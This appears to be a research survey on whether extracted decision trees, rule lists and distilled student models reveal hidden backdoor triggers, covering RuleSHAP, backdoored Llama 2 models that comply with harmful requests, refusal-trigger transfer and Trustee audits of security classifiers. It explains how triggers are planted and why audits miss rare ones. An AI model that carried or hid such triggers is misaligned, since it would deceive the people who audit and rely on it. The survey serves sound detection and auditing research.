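The decision trees had 648 to 1,058 rules per model, and none matched a trigger exactly. Reading further down the lists helps only slightly, since the average MRR@10 is 0.37 for RuleFit and 0.63 for RuleSHAP. In one of the best cases, the length of GPT-4o's answers under the most complex instructions, RuleSHAP ranked the planted condition first, with a coefficient 18 times that of the next rule.

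RuleSHAP's recovery rate was 67% for univariate triggers, 72% for conjunctive ones and 40% for non-convex ones. The 40% probably overstates how well the method recovers non-convex triggers, because only one of the three non-convex pairs with directly measured outputs, the one for reading difficulty, depends on the condition with gaps. The other two, for length and subjectivity, repeat conditions from the conjunctive instructions.

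RuleSHAP's lead also depends heavily on the judge's ratings, which Sovrano treats as supplementary because a language model produced them. On the six pairs with directly measured outputs, RuleSHAP ranked the exact rule first in 22 of 30 cases and RuleFit in 17. On the eight judge-rated pairs, RuleSHAP did so in 18 of 40 cases and RuleFit in 5. All 14 pairs come from three sets of instructions, so they amount to fewer than 14 independent tests.

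Most of the improvement comes from the weighted choice of inputs while the trees grow. RuleSHAP found 13 of the 70 exact rules without that weighting, and 33 without the weighted lasso penalty. No variant in the experiment included support in RuleSHAP's ranking, so the benefit of leaving support out is unknown.

### Does an exact match matter?

The two methods are almost equal in functional agreement. The median MCC of the top-ranked rule was about 0.75 for RuleFit and 0.76 for RuleSHAP, and for the top ten rules together it was 0.82 and 0.83. RuleFit's first rule picks out the affected topics about as well as RuleSHAP's, but it matches the planted rule exactly little more than half as often as RuleSHAP's does. Sovrano found that most missed matches had the right output or direction but at least one wrong condition or cutoff.

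A nearly correct rule may be enough for an auditor who can keep querying the model. It shows that uncommon, positive topics get unusually long answers, and the auditor can find the cutoffs with further prompts. Exactness matters more to someone who wants to block the trigger, because a rule with an MCC around 0.76 misses many triggered inputs or flags many harmless ones. Mairhöfer and colleagues found a similar difference between matching predictions and matching structure when they compared 12 ways of explaining random forests (collections of decision trees). For classification, inTrees had the best overall results on real datasets, but in simulations a different method came closest to using the same variables as the forest.

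The decision trees' score of zero is harder to interpret because Sovrano reports no MCC for them. A tree with several hundred leaves can split a planted condition across many leaves, each with extra conditions, and reproduce the behavior fairly well without containing a single exact rule.

Even a small, accurate tree can hide a common rule. Wilhelm and Zweig (2024), in *Hacking a surrogate model approach to XAI*, prove this for a fictional bank that lends only to elves with high salaries and never to ogres. If applicants' attributes are independent, a tree built with Gini impurity first tests the attribute on which the fewest applicants have the favorable value. A bank that supplies the test sample can fill it with elves, which moves the question about species to the bottom of the tree. A regulator who reads only the first few levels will not see the rule, even though it affects every ogre.

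Wilhelm and Zweig also consider a regulator who insists on equal numbers of elves and ogres. If the bank discriminates only at medium salaries, up to half of all applicants can fall in that range without species becoming the first test. In the version where no ogre gets a loan, anyone who thought to count approvals by species would expose the bank immediately.

### What carries over to rarer triggers

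Sovrano's planted conditions were short, and they would apply to between 16% and 80% of topics if the scores were independent and evenly spread. The loan pattern would apply to one application in a million. It also had 20 conditions, and no rule from RuleSHAP could have contained them all because RuleSHAP's trees were at most five levels deep.

The choice of features also made recovery easier. The program that switched the instructions on used the same scores that the extractors received, so the auditor's chosen features could always express the right condition. A backdoor in a model's weights might respond to a particular phrase, which none of the 11 scores would record. Sovrano acknowledges that the method needs features defined in advance. The scores also came from the models without the planted instructions, but an auditor who suspects a backdoor has no clean copy of the model to generate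 them.

RuleSHAP cannot choose new queries either. When SHAP needs the model's response to an altered set of scores, RuleSHAP uses its response to the most similar topic already in the data. This substitution cannot add a trigger that is missing from the sample.

The sample was also designed to detect stronger effects. Sovrano required at least 61 topics for each combination of domain, property and score, enough to detect a correlation of 0.35. If a yes/no trigger changes the output in five of 10,000 cases and nothing else produces that output, any part of the trigger that is present in half of the cases has a correlation of about 0.02 with the output. Detecting that correlation with the same reliability would take about 15,700 topics.

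The experiment does show that rules that apply to fairly few topics can rank highly. Sovrano also ran RuleSHAP on the models without planted instructions. One high-ranking rule for Llama 3.1 8B, about when its answers become subjective, applied to only 55 of the 10,544 topics in that model's pool. Telling the model to be objective on those topics lowered the average subjectivity score from 0.56 to 0.07. Nobody planted this rule, so there is no known answer to check it against. The 55 topics are also a far larger share of the pool than a one-in-a-million trigger would cover.

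The failures are better evidence about rare triggers than the successes are. Even under very helpful conditions, RuleSHAP failed to put the exact rule first in 30 of 70 cases, so an auditor can conclude little if no suspicious rule appears at the top of its list. But a rarer trigger isn't necessarily harder to recover. A trigger that consists of one unusual value in one input could be easy to isolate if the sample contains it.

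### Rules about what happens inside

Methods that inspect a network's internals can use signals that don't appear in its answers. In *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation*, Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich (2026) replace individual activations in a language model with their average values and record which answers change. RuleSHAP then learns a rule for when each activation matters. They found 1,749 influential activations across six combinations of model and task, which covered arithmetic and prompts designed to bypass safety training. For 399 of these activations, the rule reached an MCC of at least 0.70 on new examples.

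Their experiments do not include planted triggers, and the thresholds would make a rare trigger hard to find. A rule must cover at least 0.5% of the eligible examples to count as high quality. The search also drops an activation once it can be confidently estimated that replacing it changes fewer than 20% of the answers in each of the two groups being compared. An activation that matters only for a rare trigger would be kept only if one of those groups consisted largely of triggered prompts.

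Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *AntidoteRT*, tested tree learning on networks with backdoors in their weights. A white square in the corner of the image made one classifier label handwritten digits as 7 and another label German traffic signs as "watch for children". Usman and colleagues ran labeled test images through each network, recorded the node values in the last hidden layer, and fitted a decision tree for each class to separate correct answers from mistakes. The mistake rule with the most support indicates the attacker's chosen class, and the method flags any new image that matches a mistake rule for that class.

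These rules caught 86.5% of new triggered digits when given 1,250 triggered digits among 5,000 ordinary ones. Cutting the triggered examples from 1,250 to 50 lowered that rate to 54.2%. The same cut lowered the rate from 83.1% to 75.8% on small color photographs and from 95.4% to 91.8% on traffic signs. In every case, at least 98% of ordinary images raised no false alarm.

The result for the photographs is surprisingly good, given that the network was wrong about 18% of ordinary pictures. Its mistakes would have included nearly 900 ordinary pictures and only about 50 triggered ones. The tree probably succeeded because triggered pictures produce very similar values in the last layer, while the ordinary mistakes vary. Support helps here because Usman and colleagues separated the mistakes from the correct answers before they looked for rules. But this method requires someone to have triggered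 images already and know their right labels. An auditor who has these has already encountered the backdoor, and the rules help to describe and block it.

The method that Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) describe in *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* also needs triggered inputs, but nobody has to know which ones they are. They trained a ReLU network to recognize attacks from 121 facts about each connection on a computer network. Their trigger used time-to-live, a number in each data packet that limits how many routers the packet can pass through. The maximum time-to-live was between 62 and 64 in the original data, and they set it to 66 as the trigger. They planted the trigger in 1% of the data and labeled the attacks that carried it as harmless. After training, the network recognized 91.3% of ordinary attacks but only 5.2% of attacks with the trigger.

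For any one input, a ReLU network applies a linear formula to the input's features, so Høyheim and colleagues could multiply each feature's coefficient by its value to get that feature's contribution to the decision. They did this for connections that the network had classified as harmless and grouped those with similar contributions, which produced one group of 38,642 connections and another of 3,233. Every connection in the smaller group had a time-to-live of 66, while only three in the larger group did, and time-to-live was the feature whose contribution differed most between the groups. They then set to zero the weights through which time-to-live acted in the smaller group. Afterwards the network recognized 90.9% of attacks, with or without the trigger.

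A second trigger used two inputs and produced less distinct groups. About 12% of the triggered connections ended up in the larger group, compared with 0.1% for the first trigger, and the contributions differed less. Høyheim and colleagues warn that the method may be weaker against triggers with several inputs, though they tested only one dataset and planted both backdoors themselves. A pattern of 20 inputs could spread its effect even more thinly. The first trigger was not rare either, since it appeared in nearly 8% of the grouped connections. The method cannot distinguish a backdoor from strong overfitting, so an expert has to judge whether a decision based on time-to-live makes sense.

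### The missing direct test

No one appears to have published an experiment that fitted a query-based tree or rule list to a network with a trained-in backdoor and checked whether the extract contained the trigger. Huang, Zhao and Huang (2020) report a related experiment in *Embedding and Extraction of Knowledge in Tree Ensemble Classifiers*. They planted backdoor rules in collections of decision trees and recovered them with a logic solver. They also prove that recovering a rule is NP-hard, whereas planting one takes polynomial time. But their models were trees from the start, so the experiment does not show what is lost when a tree imitates a network.

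The intrusion detector would be an easy place to begin. A decision tree fitted to its outputs could separate every triggered connection with one cutoff, "maximum time-to-live above 65", if the learner chose that test and pruning did not remove it. Repeating the experiment with fewer triggered connections and with triggers that combine more inputs would show when the tree stops capturing the trigger.

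## Does a model trained on another model's outputs inherit its hidden triggers?

Nobody seems to have fitted a tree to a network with a trained-in backdoor, but several groups have fitted a second network to one. In *distillation*, a model called the student learns to imitate another, the teacher, usually because the student takes less computation to run. The student is no more readable than the teacher, but it learns from another model's answers, as a tree does in query-based extraction. Both can miss a trigger because a rare pattern almost never turns up in the queries. A ten-leaf tree that lacks a trigger may also have been too small to represent it, whereas a student with the same design and number of parameters as its teacher is large enough, because the teacher represents the trigger at that size.

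### Chosen outputs and logits

At each position in a text, a language model computes a logit zₖ for every token k and converts the logits into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ)

Here τ is the *temperature*. A high temperature makes the probabilities more equal, and a low one concentrates them on the highest-scoring token. The model then outputs a token y, often drawn at random according to these probabilities.

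A student can learn from the chosen tokens alone. If q stands for the student's own probabilities, training then reduces −log q(y), which makes the teacher's choice more likely. The student can also learn from the logits, in which case training reduces

Σₖ pₖ · log(pₖ / qₖ).

This sum is zero only if the student gives every token the same probability as the teacher does. A student trained on a classifier's outputs can learn from either the labels or the scores used to choose them. The versions of TREPAN and Trustee described earlier learn from labels.

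Suppose a backdoored teacher begins its ordinary answers with "Here" 90% of the time, with "Sure" 9.9% of the time, and with "I'm", the start of a refusal, 0.1% of the time. About three of 3,000 sampled answers will start with "I'm", but the 0.1% probability can be computed from the first-token logits of every answer.

### Six backdoors that students did not inherit

De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, started with six Llama 2 models that other researchers had backdoored so that the trigger made them more willing to answer harmful requests. De Muri and colleagues distilled each one into a clean Llama 2 model of the same size, using the teacher's logits on Alpaca, a public collection of 52,000 ordinary instructions. They gave teachers and students 300 harmful requests, with and without the trigger, and counted how often each model fully complied.

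| Backdoor | Teacher, with trigger | Teacher, without | Student, with trigger | Student, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 23.3% | 2.7% | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| MTBA | 10.3% | 5.0% | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| CTBA | 36.7% | 5.3% | 3.7% | 4.3% |
| Sleeper | 21.0% | 4.7% | 5.7% | 3.7% |
| VPI | 19.3% | 3.3% | 5.0% | 2.0% |
| RLHF-p | 93.3% | 12.7% | 2.0% | 1.3% |

Three of the students complied no more often with the trigger than without it, and the trigger raised compliance in the other three by at most 3 percentage points. Five of the six teachers had fairly weak backdoors, so their students had little to inherit. The last row is the most informative because the teacher complied with 93.3% of triggered requests and the student with only 2.0%. Judged only by whether they complied, these two models agreed on at most 8.7% of the requests with the trigger and at least 86% of those without it, so the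 fidelity gap on these harmful requests is at least 77 percentage points.

That student did not pick up the trigger, even though it imitated its teacher closely enough to lose the same eight points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The clean Llama 2 model scored 46% and the teacher scored 38%. The student began as the clean model and ended at 38%, while the other five students, which learned from the same instructions, stayed at 45% or 46%.

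De Muri and colleagues attribute the losses to the rarity of the words in these triggers, which occur in about 1% of Alpaca's instructions or not at all, so distillation provides no signal about them. They also show that triggers made of common words can survive distillation.

Putting the trigger into the training prompts helps the student learn it, as expected if rarity is the cause. In one such experiment, described in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026), a clean student picked up a backdoored teacher's harmful behavior and also became better at refusing harmful requests without the trigger. Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited or Learned?*, varied the number of triggered prompts. They trained teachers from three model families to refuse any request that contained the string "tq", then distilled them into smaller students on 3,000 prompts,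 using both chosen outputs and logits. They measured the refusal rate with "tq" minus the average rate with six similar strings, such as "zx". When no training prompt contained "tq", this difference stayed within 0.4 percentage points of zero. When 150 of the prompts ended in "tq", the students refused 95% to 97% of new requests that ended in it.

Even then, the student's trigger differed from the teacher's. Gemma teachers that had learned to refuse requests ending in the string also refused 44% to 89% of requests with the string in the middle, but their students refused only 10% to 14% of these. The Qwen teachers refused 99% of requests that ended in a wrong string, and their students refused 44%. In the Llama and Gemma families, students learned the trigger almost as well from the 150 examples without any teacher. An extracted rule could likewise have the wrong conditions even when the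 sample contains the trigger, as happened in many of RuleSHAP's near misses.

### Four ways to distill a backdoor

*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) compared a backdoor with a broader hidden property, the teacher's having trained on benchmark questions. The teachers were Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-4B (1.7 and 4 billion parameters), and each had one student of its own size and one smaller student. The students learned from 3,000 of the teacher's answers to questions in Dolly, another public collection of instructions, or from 3,000 number sequences that the teacher had continued. For each type of data, they learned from either the teacher's chosen outputs or its logits, which makes four channels.

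The benchmark training carried over even through sampled outputs. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the students' average score rose from 26.3% to 31.1% after they learned from sampled Dolly answers, and to 29.4% after they learned from sampled number sequences. The evidence from number sequences is weaker because the test has only 198 questions, so the gain amounts to about six more right answers. Qwen3-0.6B also gained 2.0 points from number sequences by a control teacher that had never trained on the benchmark, compared with 3.5 from the benchmark-trained teacher. The result for ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, is more convincing. Qwen3-0.6B's score rose from 50.0% to 57.3% with sampled Dolly answers from the benchmark-trained teacher and fell slightly, to 49.2%, with those from the control teacher.

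For the backdoor experiments, Mansurov and colleagues trained teachers to refuse any request that contained a trigger. The four triggers were the invented word "BadMagic", two arbitrary numbers, and a set of common words. The teachers refused 98.5% to 100% of triggered requests. The table shows how often the students refused them.

| Student | Trigger | Before distillation | Chosen outputs, numbers | Chosen outputs, Dolly | Logits, numbers | Logits, Dolly |
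|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | BadMagic | 0.5% | 1.0% | 1.5% | 8.0% | 16.5% |
| | Common words | 0.0% | 0.5% | 3.0% | 9.0% | 69.0% |
| | 86465 | 1.5% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 7.0% | 10.5% |
| | 19152 | 1.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 15.0% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | BadMagic | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 6.5% | 11.0% |
| | Common words | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 6.5% | 19.0% |
| | 86465 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 6.5% | 6.5% |
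| | 19152 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 8.5% | 7.0% |
| Gemma-4B | BadMagic | 4.0% | 3.5% | 2.5% | 10.5% | 41.5% |
| | Common words | 1.5% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 2.0% | 85.5% |
| | 86465 | 5.5% | 5.5% | 2.0% | 35.0% | 44.0% |
| | 19152 | 5.0% | 1.5% | 2.5% | 16.0% | 46.0% |
| Gemma-2B | BadMagic | 2.5% | 1.5% | 1.0% | 5.5% | 17.0% |
| | Common words | 1.5% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 2.5% | 56.5% |
| | 86465 | 6.0% | 5.5% | 1.5% | 12.5% | 27.0% |
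| | 19152 | 3.5% | 3.5% | 1.0% | 7.5% | 22.5% |

Students trained on chosen outputs refused 1.7% of triggered requests on average, slightly less than the 2.2% before distillation. Students trained on logits refused 20.5% on average. The student with the highest rate refused 85.5% of triggered requests but only 4% of requests without the trigger, so it had learned to respond to the trigger rather than to refuse requests in general.

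The common words fit De Muri and colleagues' explanation well. Gemma-4B reached 85.5% when it learned from logits on Dolly, where people use such words, and 2.0% on number sequences, where they do not occur. In the logits-on-Dolly column, the student the same size as its teacher refused more often than the smaller student for all eight combinations of model family and trigger. This could be because the larger student had more capacity or because it started from the same weights as its teacher. Most of these figures come from a single training run, so small differences between cells mean little.

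### Why one set of logits lost the trigger and the other kept it

Mansurov and colleagues describe the 2025 result as one about chosen outputs. But De Muri and colleagues also trained on logits, and one of their triggers, "BadMagic", left no trace in the student. The same word raised Gemma-4B's refusals from 4.0% to 41.5%, so the training method can't explain the difference.

The behavior that the trigger sets off probably explains much of it. De Muri and colleagues' teachers respond to the trigger by helping with harmful requests. Alpaca's instructions are mostly harmless, and a model is supposed to help with those anyway, so the backdoor would rarely show in the logits. A refusal backdoor can show there more easily, because a model can refuse any ordinary question. Mansurov and colleagues measured the probability their teachers assigned to the planted refusal sentence when no trigger was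 present. The average log-probability per token was −0.27 for Qwen and −0.49 for Gemma, or probabilities of about 76% and 61%. Before any backdoor training, the same models assigned the sentence about 0.7% and 4% per token, even with a trigger in the prompt. These averages include words that are easy to predict once a refusal has begun, so they exaggerate how close the teachers were to refusing. Still, the backdoor had clearly changed the teachers' probabilities on prompts without the trigger.

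The two groups also scored answers differently. De Muri and colleagues counted an answer only if a judge model gave it the top score for harmfulness, 5 out of 5. Mansurov and colleagues' judge accepted any explicit refusal. When they searched for the exact planted sentence, every student scored 0.0%, including the one the judge had scored at 85.5%, because the students had learned to refuse in different words. Sumit and colleagues also counted only answers that began with the exact planted refusal, so their near-zero result without triggered prompts does not contradict the higher figures. Rescoring their students with a more lenient judge would settle whether the two experiments really disagree.

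Some students may also have learned to refuse odd-looking requests in general. One set of logit-trained Qwen3-1.7B students gave 16 refusals for "BadMagic", and 5 of those refusals named the trigger as the problem, for instance because it is not a valid word in a database query. Mansurov and colleagues compared triggered requests with clean ones but not with requests that contained some other strange word. Sumit and colleagues made that comparison, and some of their teachers refused almost as often for the wrong string as for the real trigger. Part of the 41.5% may therefore come from a general tendency to refuse requests with nonsense words, which a student can learn without seeing the trigger.

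### How much do labels lose?

Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, isolated the difference between labels and scores in a much simpler setting. They scattered points on a plane, gave each a random label from three classes, and trained a small network, the teacher, to memorize them all. Because the labels were random, a point's label couldn't be predicted from its neighbors. They then trained students of the same size on 60% of the points and tested them on the other 40%. Students trained on labels were right about 30% of the time, roughly what guessing would achieve, while those trained on the teacher's probabilities were right about 50% of the time.

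In some experiments the students recovered everything. One teacher had memorized a table of sums without learning how to add, and a student trained on enough of its probabilities at a temperature of 10 reproduced the held-out entries perfectly. At 0.1 the advantage disappeared, because the probabilities are then almost the same as labels, which show only which score was highest. Exact scores contain more information about the teacher's weights. In a linear model with d inputs, for example, the scores for d independent examples are enough to calculate all the weights, and therefore every other answer.

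Chosen outputs contain some of this information, because enough samples reveal the probabilities behind them. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained teachers to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. The students learned only from number sequences, which contained neither names nor French. With logits from 90,000 sequences, they answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with female names and never for other prompts. With chosen outputs from 4.5 million sequences and a different teacher, one student reached 17.0% at its best and 8.5% at the end of training. The trigger was lost when Mansurov and colleagues trained on 3,000 labeled examples, but it may not be lost with a dataset a thousand times as large.

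This kind of transfer through unrelated data seems to depend on the teacher and student sharing a base model. When Dubiński and colleagues tried to pass a letter-counting skill to a student built on a different base model, the student did no better than its control. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, found that students often admitted a teacher's hidden behavior more readily than the teacher did, but this difference largely disappeared when the two had different base models.

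### Distillation as a way to clean a model

If students tend to lose triggers, a user can distill a suspect model and use the student instead. *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data* (Pang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) tests this on image classifiers. The student starts as a copy of the suspect network with some weights replaced by random values, from 1% in the early layers to 27% in some later ones. It then learns to match the original's outputs on 2,500 clean pictures. Across six kinds of backdoor in classifiers of small color photographs, the trigger's average success rate fell from 97.2% to 3.7%, while accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by about one percentage point.

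Pang and colleagues also compared training on scores with training on labels and found a very small difference. The trigger's success rate was 3.7% with scores and 2.8% with labels, so scores do not always preserve a trigger. An image classifier with ten classes produces ten scores per picture, whereas a language model produces scores for thousands of tokens at every position, so the classifier's scores may carry less information about the trigger.

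The cleaning failed for one trigger, a faint noise pattern, when the pictures came from a different collection. Its success rate stayed at 61.8% with scores and 69.5% with labels. Pang and colleagues suspect that some of those pictures, which came from the internet, contained similar noise. If so, this trigger, like the common words, survived where the training inputs resembled it.

Ying and Wu (2024) later argued in *NBA* that ordinary distillation removes backdoors poorly because it was designed to compress networks. Their method also aligns the internal activations of student and teacher, and adds artificial inputs meant to activate the backdoor so that training can correct it.

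### From students to trees and rules

None of these experiments fitted a tree or a rule list, so their implications for rule extraction are inferred. The students that lost their triggers had the capacity to hold them, so a larger tree alone probably will not recover a trigger that never appears in the queries. A tree fitted to the network's scores may keep traces of the trigger that a tree fitted to its labels would lose. Those traces would have to be visible in the scores, because a tree shares no starting weights with the network.

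Whether there is a trace depends on how the network computes the trigger. In the two-unit loan network described earlier, the unit h2 = ReLU(m − 19) stays at zero until all 20 inputs match. Every refused application therefore has the same score, −0.5, and the scores reveal nothing that the labels do not. A slightly different network gives the same answer on every application:

```
h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 - 1)
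h2 = ReLU(m - 14)               on if at least 15 of the 20 inputs match
score = h1 + 0.1 * h2 - 0.55    approve if the score is above 0
```

Here the score starts to rise when 15 of the pattern's 20 inputs match. Among 10,000 random applications with x1 = no, about 200 have a raised score, though almost certainly none contains the full pattern. Each of the 20 inputs has a correlation of about 0.07 with the score, while an irrelevant input would typically show about 0.01 by chance. Someone could therefore identify all 20 inputs from the scores without seeing a triggered application, but not from the labels, which would all be "refuse".

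A small tree would probably still leave the pattern out. The three-leaf tree that tests only x1 and x2 already reproduces 99.8% of the variation in this network's score, so a method that weighs accuracy against length would gain little accuracy from more leaves. Reproducing the rest exactly with single-input tests would take 60,460 leaves in the x1 = no branch alone. An m-of-n test like TREPAN's could express "at least 15 of these 20" in a single node, if the search got that far. But nearly all the applications on both sides of that test are refusals, so if the finished tree reports answers instead of scores, both leaves become "refuse" and TREPAN's last step merges them.

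## What have extracted trees revealed about published models?

A tree with few branches is unlikely to contain a rare trigger, but it can expose a fault that affects a large share of a model's decisions. The best evidence comes from Jacobs and colleagues, who used their tree extractor, Trustee, on seven published models for security and traffic management on computer networks. The tree's fidelity was at least 0.99 in every case. The three audits they describe in detail all concern detectors with nearly perfect scores, and each detector turned out to depend on accidents in how its data were recorded.

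Most of the scores are F1 scores. For any one class, precision is the share of the model's positive answers that are right, recall is the share of real cases that it finds, and

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall).

For fidelity, Jacobs and colleagues compute F1 with the model's answers in place of the true labels.

### A VPN detector and three header bytes

A virtual private network (VPN) sends a user's internet traffic through an encrypted connection. In 2017 another group published a neural network that tells VPN traffic from ordinary traffic by reading the first 784 bytes of each session. Its precision and recall were at least 99.9%. Trustee reduced it to three tests:

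```
byte 49 <= 17:
    byte 43 <= 1:     not VPN      1% of samples
    byte 43 >  1:     VPN         32%
byte 49 > 17:
    byte 47 <= 251:   not VPN     66%
    byte 47 >  251:   VPN          1%
```

This tree gave the same answer as the neural network on every test case, but none of the three bytes has anything to do with VPNs. Each sample begins with 40 bytes of information about the recording. In ordinary traffic, an Ethernet header containing the machines' hardware addresses comes next. About 90% of the VPN samples lack this header and go straight to the internet header, so everything after byte 39 is in a different place.

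Byte 49 is therefore a protocol number, either 6 or 17, in most VPN samples. In ordinary samples, it is part of the sending machine's hardware address and is usually larger. Two machines had a small number there, and the tests on the other two bytes handle such exceptions. Anyone who knows the file format can tell from this tree that the test data cannot show whether the network recognizes VPN traffic.

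### What happened when the three bytes changed

Jacobs and colleagues doubted that three tests could be the network's whole method. They changed bytes 43, 47 and 49 in the VPN samples to resemble ordinary traffic. According to the tree, the network should then have misclassified every VPN sample, but its scores did not change at all. They fell only when Jacobs and colleagues altered longer stretches:

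| Bytes altered | Average precision | Average recall | Average F1 | VPN samples still recognized (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.959 | 0.956 | 0.955 | about 90% |
| 43, 47 and 49 | 0.959 | 0.956 | 0.955 | about 90% |
| 32 to 63 | 0.889 | 0.861 | 0.856 | about 69% |
| 0 to 63 | 0.831 | 0.757 | 0.734 | about 46% |
| 0 to 127 | 0.753 | 0.555 | 0.398 | under 1% |

The last column is derived from the other three and is not in the original paper. The derivation assumes that the averages are weighted by class size, that about 45% of the samples are VPN traffic, and that the network never classifies ordinary traffic as VPN traffic. All 15 published figures fit these assumptions to within rounding.

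In the second row, the tree would classify every altered sample as "not VPN", while the network still classifies about nine in ten as "VPN". Fidelity is therefore about 10% on these inputs and 100% on the original test cases, a gap of about 90 percentage points in a network where nobody planted a trigger. The gap is approximate, partly because the network missed about 10% of VPN samples in this experiment even before they were altered, far more than in the published test. Jacobs and colleagues do not explain the difference.

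The gap probably arises because many cues in the data reveal the same thing. The missing Ethernet header changes the contents of every later position. Byte 23, which comes before the missing header, is also a cue. It belongs to a field that records which type of header follows, and in the two samples that Jacobs and colleagues print, it is 1 for ordinary traffic and 101 for VPN traffic. Once a tree has split on byte 49, the other bytes add almost nothing, so the learner ignores them. A neural network has no such reason to rely on just one. If it took a majority vote among 50 of these bytes, a tree that tested one of them could match it on every ordinary sample, and changing three votes would rarely affect the network's result.

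So the tree correctly showed that the data offer a shortcut, but it did not show how widely the network's reliance was spread. Blanking out the three bytes would have done nothing to repair the detector. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which examines when open language models can stand in for closed ones, similarly reports that two models can make the same predictions while relying on different parts of the input.

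The inferred figures suggest that the network did worse in the last row of the table than the coin flip to which Jacobs and colleagues compare it. A coin would catch half of the VPN samples, but the network caught almost none. It classified nearly everything as ordinary traffic even though 656 of the 784 bytes were unchanged, which is good evidence that it relied on the headers. However, a sample with 128 altered bytes may not be traffic that could ever occur, and a model can fail on such inputs for other reasons. Burger therefore recommends checking the validity of altered inputs separately from fidelity.

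### A Heartbleed detector that missed 1,000 attacks

The second audit examines a random forest, not a neural network, but Trustee works the same way because it needs only the model's outputs. The forest uses 78 measurements of each connection to classify it as ordinary traffic or one of 13 kinds of attack. One of these attacks is Heartbleed, in which an attacker sends a server a short message that overstates its length. A vulnerable server replies with as much data as the stated length, including private data from its memory.

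The test data contained only three Heartbleed attacks, compared with about 680,000 of the most common attack. Jacobs and colleagues therefore duplicated training examples of the rarer classes until the classes were balanced, and retrained the forest. The extracted tree, mentioned earlier, had 899 nodes, and they cut it to its three largest branches. The shortened tree first checked whether the server's largest reply exceeded about 12,000 bytes and, if so, classified the connection as Heartbleed.

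That is a sensible sign of the attack. But when Jacobs and colleagues removed this measurement, the next most important one, the total time between the server's packets, separated the Heartbleed examples almost as well. The recorded attackers had never closed their connections between messages, which made these times unusually long. They then generated 1,000 new attacks with the same tool, closing each connection once the server had leaked its data, and the forest recognized none of them.

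The short tree would not have predicted this failure. The new attacks produced replies of about the same size as the old ones, so the tree's first test should still have labeled them Heartbleed. Here too the surrogate and the model gave opposite answers once the inputs changed, but this time the surrogate was right about the attacks. The second round of analysis exposed the fault, with help from someone who knew how a real attacker might behave.

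The audit also shows that a rare case can survive pruning if the data are balanced first. Heartbleed made up fewer than five in a million test connections, close to the loan trigger's rate. After balancing, its branch covered 7% of the samples and easily ranked among the top three. But Jacobs and colleagues could balance the data only because each attack was already labeled, and an auditor who doesn't know which inputs contain a trigger can't duplicate them.

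### An intrusion detector that relied on time-to-live

The third detector, nPrintML, also looks for attacks, but its inputs are 4,480 individual bits from the first five packets of a connection. It had an F1 score of 0.999 on the same collection of recorded attacks. The top tests in its extracted tree used bits of the time-to-live field, which limits how many routers a packet can pass through. Høyheim and colleagues used the same field as a trigger.

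Time-to-live is a weak indicator of whether traffic is malicious, but in this dataset it showed where the traffic came from. The attacks came from outside the recorded network and the ordinary traffic from inside. Most attacks also came from a machine whose operating system starts the count at 64, while the machine behind one type of attack started it at 128, so two bits were enough to pick out that type.

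Removing the field did not solve the problem because the recordings, like the VPN data, contained many cues that could replace one another. Jacobs and colleagues removed one prominent feature after another and retrained the detector each time. It still scored 0.990 when only the bits for TCP options (optional settings in a packet's header) remained.

They then tested the original detector on about 4,000 connections sampled from 12 hours of traffic at a university campus. Its average F1 score was 0.282. It recognized 14% of the port scans, which look for open entry points, and none of the 1,344 denial-of-service attempts, which try to overwhelm a server. The labels came from another detection system and may contain errors, but these are unlikely to explain why the detector missed every denial-of-service attempt.

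In this case the tree helped explain why the detector missed port scans on new data. One of its branches identified scans by checking whether a second packet was missing. Most scans in the training data had one packet, but most of those on campus had two, so the detector missed them. The surrogate was clearly useful outside its test distribution here, which shows that the VPN result is not a general rule.

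The other four audits covered an anomaly detector made of many small neural networks, a model that identifies operating systems, another that identifies household devices, and one that sets the quality of streamed video. Jacobs and colleagues found clear signs that the device model relied on port numbers. They concluded that the anomaly detector was vulnerable to unfamiliar inputs and that the operating-system and video models might be too. They summarize these cases only briefly in the main paper.

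### Common shortcuts and rare triggers

All of these faults affect many inputs. The largest branch of the VPN tree covers two thirds of the samples, and the Heartbleed branch covers 7% after balancing. Top-k pruning finds such faults well because they are in the largest branches. They are also easier to find because a shortcut usually works for a whole class, so the tree can express it in one or two tests.

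A trigger has neither advantage. If the VPN detector had also contained a backdoor that labeled one specific 20-byte sequence as ordinary traffic, the tree would probably have had the same three tests and the same perfect score. Jacobs and colleagues did not design Trustee to find backdoors, and they warn that a clean result "does not mean that the black-box model can be trusted".

The Trustee audits don't show how common such faults are. They could cover only models whose code and data were public, and the paper calls its cases "in no way representative" of the field. The audits also depended on experts. Trustee produced the tests on bytes 43, 47 and 49, but a person had to work out what those bytes meant and why they shouldn't matter. An expert might not recognize a trigger even if it appeared in the tree, because a pattern of ordinary-looking values wouldn't contradict anything the expert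 knows.

### Later audits

Since 2022, other researchers have investigated similar faults, mostly without extracting trees. In *Beyond Measurement Metrics*, Cherepanov, Sessler and colleagues (2026) examined the dataset behind the VPN detector, but for the task of recognizing which application produced a packet. They described each connection by its two port numbers and its protocol, and found that on average 87% of an application's combinations occurred with no other application. A model could therefore do well by memorizing port numbers.

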